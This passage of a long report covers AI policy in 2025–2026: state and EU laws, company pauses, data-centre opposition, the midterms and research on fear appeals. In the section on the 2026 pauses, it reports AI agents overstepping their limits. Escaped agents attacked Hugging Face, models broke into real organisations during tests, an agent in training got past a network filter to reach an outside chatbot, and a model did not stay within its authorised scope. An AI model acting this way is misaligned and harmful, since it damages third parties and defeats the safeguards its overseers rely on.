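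New York's law became milder in the same way. In June 2025 the legislature passed the RAISE Act, which would have banned the release of any frontier model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after getting legislators to agree to replace the ban with requirements similar to California's, although developers will have only 72 hours to report an incident. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (Mondaq, 2026).

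In August 2025, Illinois banned companies from offering therapy by AI, with fines of up to $10,000. The state's association of social workers had supported the ban, and its members had an interest in protecting their jobs as well as their patients.

Worry about AI clearly caused the Californian and New York laws, because the legislators and campaigners who wrote them feared a catastrophe and gave that fear as their reason. They won disclosure and reporting requirements but not a way to delay a dangerous model, the one part that might have changed the pace of AI.

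Industry allies in Congress then tried to block state AI laws, and in 2025 the House of Representatives voted to stop states from enforcing most of them for ten years. The Senate removed that provision by 99 votes to 1. Faegre Drinker's *Potential Challenges to State AI Laws, Senate Hearing on AI and More* (2025) called the rejection overwhelming. Governors and attorneys general from both parties had objected to the provision, as had child-safety groups. That December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court instead.

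### Promises taken back

The European Union has the broadest AI law but has postponed much of it. The AI Act imposes duties on "high-risk" uses, such as screening job applicants or deciding who gets credit. Companies were due to start complying with those duties on 2 August 2026. Six days earlier, an amendment took effect that moved the deadline to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The technical standards companies were supposed to follow weren't ready, and many European companies had lobbied for a delay because they feared falling behind American and Chinese rivals.

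The same amending law added a ban, effective December 2026, on AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material. European lawmakers were still responding to public concern, but they acted quickly on a harm with identifiable victims while postponing duties that most voters had never heard of.

In 2023, Anthropic published a policy in which it promised to stop developing more capable models if it couldn't make them safe enough. In February 2026, it rewrote the policy so that it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). This is the trust problem from Grace's game. The pledge could bind Anthropic only as long as its managers thought stopping alone was worthwhile.

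### The pauses of 2026

Within months, both OpenAI and Anthropic stopped some of their work. On 7 August OpenAI said it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached the "critical" level of hacking ability. It halted any internal work on the model that did not meet stricter controls, according to Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026). OpenAI acted on its own assessment, but the "critical" level is part of a set of rules it first published in December 2023, when governments and its own staff were worried about catastrophic risks. This is the clearest case of a company applying a rule that came out of earlier concern.

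After hundreds of its escaped agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July, OpenAI announced on 18 August that it would pause part of the training that prepares its latest models for release for two weeks (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026). It also delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. OpenAI plans to rewrite its safety rules, which suggests that the existing ones were inadequate.

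On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests. In its 31 August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, it said it had halted external tests of hacking ability and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. Here too, these measures followed incidents. Anthropic had already dropped its general pledge to pause, so the pledge can't have forced it to stop.

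The broadest pause came in late September, when OpenAI stopped all other training and testing of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools. The Press Trust of India traced this to 20 September, when an agent in training got past a network filter and consulted an outside chatbot. The Associated Press linked it to agents that had probed American government websites over the summer. OpenAI then shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026).

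Advocacy was not the stated reason for any of these pauses, but there was outside pressure. In September, Florida's attorney general asked a judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, and OpenAI pointed to its pause in response, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*. Even a company that didn't care about safety would have had to stop its agents from hacking other people's computers, if only to avoid paying for the damage, but it might not have halted training of its best models or told the public why. Years of concern had also led both companies to create safety teams and tests that could detect such problems.

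These pauses were quite different from what the 2023 signatories had wanted. Each company decided alone when to stop and restart, and competitors kept going. Anthropic launched a new model on 22 September, and Google announced one on 30 September, while OpenAI's broadest pause was only days old.

### From a staff letter to a White House accord

In July 2026 more than 1,000 employees of AI companies signed the letter "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the American government to support an international effort to build the technical tools and institutions needed to control the speed of automated AI development, as CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports. They wanted the ability to slow down together and did not ask their own employers to stop first.

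On 12 September, days after the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned, Amodei published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of development across the industry, and seeking cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the first proposal, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). The similar titles suggest that the staff letter influenced Amodei, but two months of incidents at both companies had given him other reasons to write, and some of his staff may have got the idea from him.

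Anthropic, Amodei's company, also had less to lose from a slowdown than its competitors did. It and OpenAI had the strongest models, and a slower race would make it harder for others to catch up. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, which was behind, implied that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary. In August he had objected to the idea that safety requires "an extreme concentration of power" (quoted in Athrappully, 2026). Both men took positions that suited their companies, which doesn't show who was right but is a reason to watch what the companies do. Putting evaluators inside a company would be a real change, but developers can still limit what they see or stop using them, as the Associated Press pointed out.

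Trump also moved toward more oversight of AI. In June he signed an order asking companies to let officials examine new models for up to 30 days before release, after abandoning an earlier version because he didn't want to slow innovation. Companies can decline, and the government has not published the standards it uses. In mid-September, according to Axios, he was still saying that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. On 29 September he and the companies' leaders signed the accord on outside audits.

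Such a quick change is hard to explain without the incidents and the public reaction to them. The Associated Press also reported that several of Trump's policy changes came after Coxon's resignation, though that order doesn't prove his warning caused them. The accord closely resembles the voluntary commitments that companies made to the White House in 2023, and the administration has not explained how it will monitor compliance. Companies can satisfy the accord with audits they would have arranged anyway, so it has not yet been shown to change what they do.

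### Congress and the courts

By early December 2026 Congress had not passed a law on the safety of frontier AI, despite many proposals. A bill introduced in November by Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, would require developers to give the National Security Agency access to powerful models before release. The agency would have 30 days to review each model, with a possible 30 more, and developers would generally have to follow its recommendations before releasing the model, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. The bill would give the federal government a power over releases that the British institute lacks and the state laws do not provide.

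Some of the obstacles have little to do with AI. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes incoming Democratic committee leaders lobbying against a special House panel on AI because it would take business away from their committees. Lori Trahan, a Democrat, was rewriting a bill on frontier AI so that it would override only state laws weaker than the federal one, but her Republican co-author had not agreed to the change. However, more than two dozen House members from both parties formed a caucus on AI safety.

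On 12 November, the consumer group Public Citizen, Irreplaceable's education fund and two other non-profits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and Musk's AI company in San Francisco. They want an order that would stop each company from developing or deploying any system more capable than its best current one, according to Athrappully. This halt would be stricter than the one the signatories sought in 2023 because it would have no end date.

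The plaintiffs rely on California's law against unfair business practices. They argue, among other things, that the companies have violated the state's policy of promoting safe frontier AI. SB 53 presumably helps them show that the state has such a policy, so a mild law can support a stronger demand later. The plaintiffs also use the executives' warnings. CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech* mentions one of these, Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance of disastrous outcomes. If such statements cost companies money in court, executives may stop making them, and the public would lose one of its best sources of early warning.

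The plaintiffs face a hard case because private parties who sue under this law have to show that they lost money or property, and a judge would need a way to decide which new system counts as more capable. State governments have a better chance of winning narrower orders. Eight states sued OpenAI in October over harm to ChatGPT users, and they also want to bar it from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that those models share human values.

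### Why popular worry often stops short of law

A majority of Americans have wanted slower AI for years, yet there is no federal law to slow it. In *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), a study of corporate takeover rules in several rich countries, the political scientist Pepper Culpepper offered a general explanation for such gaps. Few voters follow subjects like takeover rules, so politicians gain little by learning about them and rely on what companies say. Managers then usually get the rules they want, whatever the public would prefer. When a subject becomes prominent, as executive pay did, politicians can win votes by opposing business, and lobbying becomes much less effective.

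The record on AI fits this fairly well. The attempt to block state laws became a public fight and lost 99 to 1. The European delay passed in a package of technical amendments that few voters noticed. SB 1047 got a lot of attention in the technology industry, but few Californians would have changed their vote over it, so Newsom could safely side with the companies.

Companies also supply much of the expertise that lawmakers hear. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) examined six Senate hearings on AI from 2023 and 2024 and found that the 21 witnesses overwhelmingly represented the technology industry. OpenAI's Sam Altman called regulation essential at one early hearing, but fifteen months later the company was lobbying against a minor safety provision, according to the AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation*. Companies and investors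 also have money to spend. Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes many AI rules, had raised more than $100 million when The Decoder published *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions*.

The AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, also blames some of the worriers. It argues that fear of human extinction often drew attention away from harms AI was already causing and from laws governments could already enforce. This was a fair criticism of 2023, but it applies less well to the state lawsuits of 2026, in which officials used existing laws against both kinds of danger.

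Governments sometimes consult the public on AI. Aaronson and Moreno (2025), in *Lost in Translation*, compared consultations in the United States, Colombia and Australia. The three governments received 326, 73 and 510 responses, or about one for every million Americans, 700,000 Colombians and 50,000 Australians. None publicised its consultation widely. The American consultation had 52 sub-questions. Colombians had just over a week to respond, and their government published its final plan six days later with the draft's structure and content unchanged. Australia did best, with roundtables, an online town hall and a report explaining how submissions had led to a temporary group of expert advisers. Aaronson and Moreno still didn't consider any of the three governments responsive.

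They judged responsiveness mainly by whether officials could show how they had used the comments, which is different from whether people got what they wanted. The American consultation was about AI models that anyone can download, and the anonymous respondents strongly favoured them. In July 2024 the agency recommended against restricting such models for the time being. Those respondents got the outcome they wanted, whether or not their comments influenced it, but they were not typical of the public, which thought AI was moving too fast. A consultation with so few responses is a poor guide to public opinion even when officials take it seriously.

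AI became far more prominent in late 2026, and by Culpepper's reasoning AI companies should now find it harder to get their way. Their best opportunity will come later, when officials write the detailed rules and most voters have stopped paying attention.

### Has AI slowed down?

AI progress sped up in the years after the pause letter and did not visibly slow down in 2026. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines models' scores on many tests into a single index of capability. It found that the best score had grown about 90% faster after April 2024 than before. GPT-4 scored about 126 in March 2023. The best score was 150 in August 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5, and 167 in September 2026, when it released Astra. That last rise is about 16 points a year, compared with the average of 14 that Epoch gives for the period since September 2024.

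This is good evidence against a large effect. At 14 points a year, a six-month halt by every developer would have lowered the index by about 7 points, which would be hard to miss. A two-week pause would have lowered it by about half a point. Epoch's figures for one older model, OpenAI's o1, differ by nearly that much between editions of its table, so a pause as short as OpenAI's in August wouldn't be visible in the index.

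The index also cannot show how fast AI would have advanced if nobody had worried. Developers spent much more on computing in 2026 than two years earlier, and their own models did more of the programming, so one might have expected progress to accelerate again. Caution may have prevented that, or each further advance may have become harder. The best score also depends on only one model at a time, so one company can stop completely without affecting it if another releases a better model.

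OpenAI had already finished Astra when it began its broadest pause in late September, so any delay from that pause would appear in the models of late 2026 and 2027. The index also measures only what the best models can do, so it would rise just as fast if developers reported every incident and outsiders checked every release.

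## Has opposition to data centres slowed AI?

Far more voters can help block an AI data centre than can influence how OpenAI trains a model. These warehouses of specialised chips need land, cooling water and a great deal of electricity, and developers usually need permission from local or state officials to get them. Data centres are therefore the clearest current test of whether public concern can slow AI by cutting off something it physically needs. If residents blocked enough data centres, AI companies would have fewer chips and AI should advance more slowly. But developers may build elsewhere, and a company short of chips can make its customers wait while its researchers carry on.

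### The Texas pause

In 2025 Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, said that his state would be the "epicenter of AI development". In August 2026, about three months before he faced re-election, he announced that Texas would stop issuing new permits for data centres. Nazzaro and Frazin's *Voters fiercely reject data centers* describes an immense swell of public anger between the two statements. Abbott had no other obvious reason to abandon the policy, so public concern very probably caused the reversal. The reversal could matter a great deal, because Texas accounts for about a quarter of the data-centre capacity due to open in the United States by 2030, according to a GLJ Research estimate in Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections*.

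The pause was weaker than it sounded. Public Citizen found that an automatic system was still issuing some permits, and the state then shut it down. Abbott also ordered a review of data centres' applications to connect to the electricity grid. According to Inc. Russia (2026), ERCOT, the company that runs most of the Texas grid, then suspended one of the main stages in processing them. This suspension may matter more than the pause on permits, because a data centre without a grid connection has to generate its own power. Neither measure stopped work on sites that already had the permits and grid approval they needed, so the pause can hardly have removed any working capacity by the election.

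Gina Hinojosa, Abbott's Democratic opponent, said the pause was "in name only" and promised a real moratorium. New York had already adopted the country's first statewide moratorium in July, which lasts one year and covers new sites of 50 megawatts or more.

### What voters decided in November

On 3 November, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres and favoured new limits in 40 of them, according to the National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). Ohio had 21 of the 41. Other tallies differ slightly. The libertarian magazine Reason also counts 41 measures but says opponents of data centres lost two. The Straits Times' *US midterms* cites a count of at least 45 by Redbud Consulting, which ran an election tracker. This total may be higher because Redbud Consulting's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) includes advisory questions and referendums on single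 sites as well as outright bans. *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026* (McCauley, 2026), written for the election website Ballotpedia, counts 47 measures from the start of the year to 13 November, 46 of which went against data centres.

These results come from places where somebody cared enough to put a question on the ballot, so they don't show how the average town would vote. The measures also vary in strength. Some are temporary, lasting 180 days, for example. The most common type limits how much electricity a site may draw, typically to 25 megawatts, or roughly what 20,000 homes use. That is enough for an ordinary company's servers but not for a modern AI campus, which may need ten or forty times as much. State law often protects projects that already have approval, according to the National Law Review, which added that existing sites might command higher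 rents because new competitors would find it harder to build. Companies that secured their capacity early may therefore gain from the restrictions.

Harwood, a North Dakota town of fewer than a thousand people, is the one exception on most lists. Residents learned in the late summer of 2025 that Applied Digital planned a $3 billion data centre there, and construction began within a month. Michael Swartz, a local software developer, organised and paid for a campaign for a measure to require independent reviews and public hearings for large industrial projects. It lost 325 to 105, and Swartz complained that the town had worded the question so badly that "even I would've voted no". The measure would not have affected the existing site anyway, as Greenwood (2026) points out in *North Dakota town bucks trend by voting in favor of data centers*. The mayor and the chamber of commerce campaigned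 against it, and a councillor warned that the company might take its land, and the taxes on it, out of the town. A town has much more to lose by opposing a project once it is under way and paying taxes.

Hinojosa beat Abbott in Texas, and Keisha Lance Bottoms won in Georgia, which Republicans had governed for more than two decades. Both Democrats had campaigned partly on a moratorium on data centres. Ohio, another centre of construction, also elected a Democratic governor, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026). These governors could do more than any town council to restrict building. But Hinojosa does not take office until January 2027, so her promised moratorium had not begun by early December.

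Investors took the results seriously. The sell-off after the election hit companies that own or rent out computing power as well as Nvidia and the wider Nasdaq, according to Freedom Bunker's *Out Of 45 Data Center Votes Across America* (2026). A shortage of data centres alone should have helped the owners of existing ones, so investors probably also feared slower growth or stricter rules on AI. But the election wasn't the only bad news, as there were also reports around that time that Microsoft was winding down a deal to rent AI computing power from Oracle.

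### How much it mattered to voters

In NBC's midterm exit poll, 23% of voters called data centres "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33% called them a "major" factor. 76% said they would oppose a new data centre in their own community. Yet voters ranked corruption, the economy, petrol prices and the state of democracy as greater concerns. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) also reports that over half of voters considered data centres a major factor, but it may be drawing on the same poll, since the American networks usually share one.

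News reports differ on what the question covered. Nazzaro and Frazin say it was about "data centers", Reason says "AI data centers", and the Free Press Journal, relying on the news service Stateline, says "AI and data centers". A voter who feared losing her job to AI but had no data centre nearby might well answer yes to the third version and no to the first.

In an NBC poll in October, however, only 3% of voters named AI data centres as the most important issue facing the country. This is compatible with the 23% result, because people can call several issues crucial but can name only one as the most important. A campaign backed by 23% of voters can put a lot of pressure on politicians, but much less if those voters always give priority to other issues, such as the price of petrol.

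The results don't show clearly that the issue decided any race. Reason mentions an analysis in which Democrats who featured data centres in their advertising did worse than those who didn't, and suggests that it was hard to stand out because Republicans had turned against data centres too. Democrats in difficult races may also have used the issue more. Republican candidates did see a danger in supporting data centres. Popular Information's *Trump praises data centers* reports that while President Trump was calling data centres a "Golden Goose", his political committee sent North Carolina voters a leaflet accusing a Democrat of being "open to large AI data centers". The Democrat had in fact called for a short moratorium. Abbott and the Texas attorney general, Ken Paxton, both changed their position on data centres and still lost. They might have lost by more if they hadn't, but Republicans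 in general also did very badly that night.

There is much stronger evidence that opposition to data centres changed politicians' positions than that it changed election results. Within about a year, politicians in both parties went from competing to attract data centres to competing to criticise them.

### Electricity bills or AI?

Most of the complaints would apply to any large factory. In Harwood, residents worried about noise, water, air quality, electricity bills, traffic and the character of a small town. Reason says that voters' main concern is that data centres will push up electricity prices. The ballot measures fit that explanation, since a 25-megawatt limit protects the local grid, while a measure aimed at AI would presumably restrict what the computers do.

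Some of the opposition is also about AI itself. CBS News found that voters who thought AI harmful were more likely to oppose a data centre nearby. Brendan Steinhauser, a former Republican campaign manager who now runs the Alliance for Secure AI, told Nazzaro and Frazin that data centres represent people's fear "about being replaced by AI", along with rising energy prices. His job gives him a reason to emphasise AI, but he may be right that people who can't vote against AI directly will vote against data centres instead.

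The timing of the rise in opposition doesn't show whether it came from worry about AI or about electricity bills. In surveys by the Annenberg Public Policy Center, the share of American adults who opposed a new data centre nearby rose from 49% in the spring of 2026 to 61% in August. In between, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, but air conditioning also makes electricity bills more noticeable in summer. A survey could help distinguish the two causes by asking whether people would still object if the developer paid for all its own power. No exit-poll results reported so far show whether they would.

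The difference matters because a company can address complaints about electricity bills by covering the costs. The National Law Review suggests that projects that fund their own infrastructure or generate power on site may win approval more easily. In Pike County, Ohio, OpenAI and its partners plan a data centre with its own 9.1-gigawatt gas-fired power station, larger than any gas-fired station now operating, according to Truthdig's *Data Center Group Spent Millions to Influence Ohio Election* (2026). That would reduce demand on the public grid but add air pollution and greenhouse gases. If bills are the main complaint, opposition may change how developers power AI more than how much of it they build, which would not help people who object to AI itself.

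### What the industry's money bought

The AI industry spent heavily to influence the elections, mostly through super PACs, political committees that can spend unlimited sums as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. There are two main networks. Leading the Future, funded largely by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and its founders and by OpenAI's president and his wife, wants light regulation and a single set of federal rules. Public First, which has backing from Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards.

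*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), an analysis of federal election records for the news site The Intercept, found that the two networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries. Of this, $21.3 million was spent for or against a single candidate, Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's RAISE Act who was running for Congress in Manhattan. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) gives a slightly higher count, with Leading the Future spending more than $8.1 million against him and Public First about $15 million for him. Bores lost by about four points. But the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, and he had the support of the governor and $10 million in help from a committee backed by the former mayor Michael Bloomberg. Bores's defeat therefore removed an opponent of Leading the Future without giving it an obvious ally, and the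 network's spending may have had little to do with the result.

After that the networks became cautious. Only 5% of their direct spending went to contested races in the general election, according to an analysis Sledge published five days before the vote. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) reports from the same analysis that Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on the general election by 26 October while holding $34 million in cash, and that Public First had spent $1.1 million. Sledge's explanation is that the committees had realised how unpopular AI had become. That is plausible, but another reason to give money to candidates who are certain to win is that they might remember the support once they are in Congress.

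Committees linked to Leading the Future made the biggest late bet, spending $4.8 million to back Darline Graham, a Republican senator in South Carolina. She lost to a Democrat who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". Most Republicans that either network backed also lost, and even Sam Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. The defeats are weak evidence about the money's effect because Republicans did badly nearly everywhere, and the wins are even weaker evidence because most were in safe seats.

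The industry also advertised for data centres themselves. In September and October, Build American AI, a non-profit linked to Leading the Future, spent about $2.5 million on television advertisements in Ohio that praised the jobs and investment data centres bring. Ohioans then voted for limits in all 21 local measures, according to Ballotpedia. Nobody knows how they would have voted without the advertisements, but the campaign did not reverse public opinion.

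### Projects blocked and capacity lost

Data Center Watch, a group that tracks local opposition, found that residents had blocked or delayed at least 75 data centres, worth about $130 billion, in the first three months of 2026. That was nearly as many projects as in all of 2025. This is the best evidence that opposition has affected construction, and it predates both the Texas pause and the November votes.

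The tally still counts plans, and "blocked or delayed" covers both a project that a council has rejected for good and one that will open six months late. The $130 billion is what developers said they would spend, often over many years and on later phases that they might never have built. Some developers also consider several sites for a single data centre, so losing one may have little effect. A project counts as lost capacity only if the developer could otherwise have financed it, powered it and filled it with chips, and nobody has replaced it elsewhere.

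Total data-centre construction kept growing through the first half of 2026. Census Bureau figures for July showed it about 60% above the level of a year earlier, according to Rim Country Gazette's *AI Companies Dump $265 Million Into Midterms to promote Data Centers* (2026). Local opposition had not stopped the expansion, even after a quarter in which it affected 75 projects, though the rise might have been larger without it.

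The effects of the November votes will take longer to appear, because a site that fails to get approval in 2026 would probably not have opened until around 2028. Some votes also don't directly decide whether a data centre gets built. Voters in Clarksville, Arkansas, were due to decide on 1 December whether to uphold up to $55 billion in bond financing for one, but McCauley notes that rejecting the bonds would not itself prevent anyone from building it.

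### How long would a loss delay AI?

Suppose that the computing capacity available to AI developers multiplies by *g* every year, and that opposition removes a share *f* of it once. Capacity falls to 1 − *f* of what it would have been, then goes on growing at the old rate. Developers reach every later level *d* years late, where *g* to the power *d* equals 1/(1 − *f*). Taking logarithms gives

d = ln(1/(1 − f)) / ln(g).

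For a loss of 25%, the numerator is ln(1/0.75), or about 0.288. If capacity grows fivefold each year, the denominator is ln(5), or about 1.609, and the delay is 0.18 years, or about two months. If capacity grows 2.5-fold each year, the delay is about four months.

| Share of capacity lost | Growth of 5 times a year | Growth of 2.5 times a year | Growth of 1.6 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.8 months | 1.4 months | 2.7 months |
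| 25% | 2.1 months | 3.8 months | 7.3 months |
| 50% | 5.2 months | 9.1 months | 17.7 months |

The growth rates are illustrative, and the pattern matters more than any single figure. The lowest rate is taken from the 60% rise in construction. It is best treated as a slow case, because construction is not the same as capacity and newer chips do more work in the same building. When capacity grows this fast, a few more months of growth make up for even a very large loss.

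The answer changes if opposition slows the rate at which computing capacity grows. Suppose local limits and scarce power reduced that growth from 2.5 times a year to 2 times, and kept it there. Developers would fall almost three months further behind each year. A tenfold increase in capacity would take 3.3 years instead of 2.5, and a hundredfold increase 6.6 years instead of 5. A modest obstacle that applies to every new project, such as rules on grid connections, may therefore delay AI more than a cancellation that makes the news.

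Relocation would shorten the delay. If developers rebuild 80% of the lost capacity elsewhere without losing time, a 25% loss becomes a 5% loss, and at growth of 2.5 times a year the delay shrinks from nearly four months to about three weeks. Analysts quoted in the Free Press Journal expect some projects to move to other states, but those states would need spare electricity, which takes time to find. Some capacity could also go abroad, where any safety rules that Congress might pass would not apply.

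Texas is a rough guide to the largest effect now in prospect. If a moratorium eliminated every planned data centre in the state and none were replaced, the United States would lose about a quarter of the capacity due by 2030. At growth of 2.5 times a year, that would set American developers back by nearly four months. The actual delay should be much shorter, because many of the sites already have permits, some of the others would move, and a moratorium that lasts only until Texas writes new rules would postpone projects rather than cancel them.

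Even that estimate assumes that frontier AI slows in proportion to total computing capacity. Developers use much of their capacity to serve customers, and they can raise prices, limit use or find more efficient methods before they cut back on training new models. A shortage would probably affect AI users and smaller companies that rent chips before it affected the frontier systems that worry people most.

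## How does fear affect the judgement of voters and lawmakers?

If many of the people who voted against data centres in November were afraid of AI itself, they may have chosen a poor target, because blocking a building does little to affect AI systems. Some critics think fear generally leads to such mistakes by making voters forget how likely a danger is and pushing lawmakers into hasty rules. Researchers have tested parts of this claim since the 1950s, mostly with frightening messages about health.

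### Do frightening messages work?

A fear appeal is a message that describes the harm people will suffer if they don't follow its advice. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) pooled the results of 127 articles, which covered 248 separate samples and 27,372 people. Each experiment compared the attitudes, intentions or behaviour of people who saw a frightening message with those of people who saw a milder one or none.

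On average the frightening messages worked, with an effect size of 0.29. This means the frightened group's average score was 0.29 standard deviations higher than the comparison group's, where the standard deviation measures how much individuals vary. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average person in the frightened group was more persuaded than about 61% of the comparison group. The effect was modest and varied a great deal between experiments.

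Much of the theory about fear appeals concerns efficacy, the belief that one can do something about the threat. A smoker, for example, needs to believe both that she can quit and that quitting will protect her. Messages that offered this assurance had an average effect of 0.43, compared with 0.21 for those that didn't. The average was also 0.43 for messages that recommended a single act, such as getting vaccinated, and 0.21 for those that recommended a repeated one, such as exercising. Messages were more effective when they described the harm as both severe and likely to affect the reader, and when more of the audience were women. Making a moderately frightening message more frightening did not make it more effective, though only 21 samples tested this.

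Tannenbaum and colleagues found no type of message or audience for which fear appeals backfired on average, but individual messages sometimes do backfire. *Misinformation lingers in memory*, a study of vaccine myths, describes an experiment in which pictures of sick children strengthened the false belief that vaccines cause autism. According to *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors*, other researchers still argue that fear makes people defensive and works only in rare cases.

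It is also easier to change what people think than what they do. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviewed 54 articles, and only one measured whether people got vaccinated. That article found that adding a fear appeal to a flipchart about tetanus made no difference.

### From health to politics

Of the samples that Tannenbaum and colleagues pooled, 202 concerned health and only 13 concerned the environment or society. The average effect in those 13 was 0.24, with a plausible range from almost zero to 0.45. Most samples consisted of university students, and participants usually saw one message with no opposing reply, whereas voters hear both sides.

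Efficacy is also harder to achieve in politics. Someone who reads about tetanus can protect herself with an injection, but if she reads that AI may escape human control, she can't protect herself alone. She has to believe that a government could fix the problem and that her own effort might help persuade it. Some political acts do resemble the ones that fear promotes best. A vote to limit a local data centre takes a few minutes, happens once and may have a visible result. This could be one reason people who feel powerless over AI turned out against data centres.

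Climate change is a closer comparison with AI, because individuals can do little about either. Charles Ogunbode and colleagues (2022) surveyed 12,246 people in 32 countries. More anxious people reported more environmentally friendly behaviour in 24 countries but more activism in only 12, and worse mental wellbeing in 31. The survey can't show whether anxiety caused the behaviour, since people who join a campaign may become more anxious from what they learn there.

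Madalina Vlasceanu and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 59,440 people in 63 countries to one of eleven treatments or a comparison group. One treatment, a gloomy account of the effects of climate change, increased people's willingness to share climate information on social media by about 12%, more than any other treatment. But participants could also do a tedious task to have real trees planted, and those who had read the gloomy account did less of it. Fatigue may explain part of that drop. Even so, the best evidence is that alarm about climate change encourages easy actions and may discourage laborious ones, which is a mixed result for campaigners who need people to keep coming to meetings.

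### What anxious people read, trust and accept

The political scientists Bethany Albertson and Shana Gadarian studied political fear in *Anxious Politics* (2015). Their opening chapter, *Anxiety in Democratic Life*, describes anxiety as the unpleasant feeling people have when a situation seems threatening, uncertain and out of control. Anxiety differs from anger, in which people are certain who is to blame.

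Albertson and Gadarian asked some participants to list their worries about immigration, to make them anxious, and asked others to list any thoughts they had about it. Everyone could then choose news stories to read. The closing chapter, *Anxiety and Democratic Citizenship*, reports that the worried group read more about immigration and preferred stories that presented it as a threat. Democrats and Republicans did this equally, but only the anxious Republicans remembered more of the threatening stories and agreed with them more.

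Anxiety's effect on trust depended on the issue. Anxiety about flu or smallpox increased trust in doctors and federal health agencies, and did not reduce trust in anyone. Anxiety about immigration increased trust in Republican politicians and reduced trust in Democratic ones, even among Democrats. Albertson and Gadarian explain this by issue ownership, the idea that voters think one party handles an issue better, regardless of what they think of its policies.

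Anxious people also accepted policies that promised protection. News about smallpox raised support for the official measures against an epidemic. Democrats who listed their worries about immigration moved towards tighter restrictions, but those who watched threatening campaign advertisements with scary music did not. People seem to resist fear when somebody is obviously trying to scare them. In both parties, people who were anxious about climate change gave more support to Democratic policies such as stricter fuel-efficiency standards. The climate result is weaker because the participants were anxious before the study, and they may have worried more because they already favoured such policies.

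All these experiments measured effects soon after people became anxious, so they can't show how long the effects last. Early in the coronavirus pandemic, Albertson and Gadarian wrote on the political science site Good Authority that people who are anxious about health usually trust experts. Within months, Americans had divided by party over whether to believe health officials. The finding may therefore hold only while the parties agree about whom to trust.

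### Ignoring the odds

In 2002 the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued that when an outcome arouses strong emotion, people respond to how bad it would be and hardly at all to how likely it is. He called this probability neglect. Part of his evidence was an experiment by Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee, who asked people what they would pay to avoid imaginary risks. The typical person would pay $1 to avoid a 1% chance of losing $20, and $18 to avoid a 99% chance. For a painful electric shock, the same increase in probability raised the amount only from $7 to $10.

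Ignoring probability can lead people to demand expensive protection from an unlikely danger, or to accept a larger but less frightening risk to escape a dreaded one, as Germany arguably did when it closed nuclear reactors and burned more coal. It also makes people underreact when a danger becomes more likely. People in the experiment overpaid to avoid a 1% chance of a shock only relative to what they would pay to avoid a near-certain one. A voter with the same habit would be no more afraid of AI, and no more eager to act, if experts raised their estimate of disaster from 1% to 20%.

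Sunstein and the economist Timur Kuran explained in 1999 how such fears spread. People judge a danger partly by how easily examples come to mind, which psychologists call the availability heuristic. Talking about a danger makes examples easier to recall, so the danger seems likelier and people talk about it more. Kuran and Sunstein called this an availability cascade. Some people join because they assume so many others must know something. Others have doubts but keep quiet because they don't want to look callous or foolish. Activists, journalists and companies can start a cascade deliberately by publicising a well-chosen case.

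In a cascade, people mistake repetition for new evidence. Suppose a woman thinks there is a 10% chance that a waste dump is making people ill, and that she is twice as likely to hear a report of illness if it is than if it isn't. One report should raise her estimate to 18%, and five independent reports should raise it to 78%. But if five newspapers all repeat the same report, her estimate should stay at 18%.

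### Love Canal

Kuran and Sunstein's best-known case is Love Canal, a neighbourhood in Niagara Falls, New York. Between 1942 and 1953 the Hooker Chemical Company filled an abandoned canal there with about 21,000 tons of chemical waste. It then covered the dump and sold the land to the school board for one dollar, with a warning in the deed. The board built a school on the site, and developers built houses around it. After several wet years in the 1970s, chemicals began to seep into basements.

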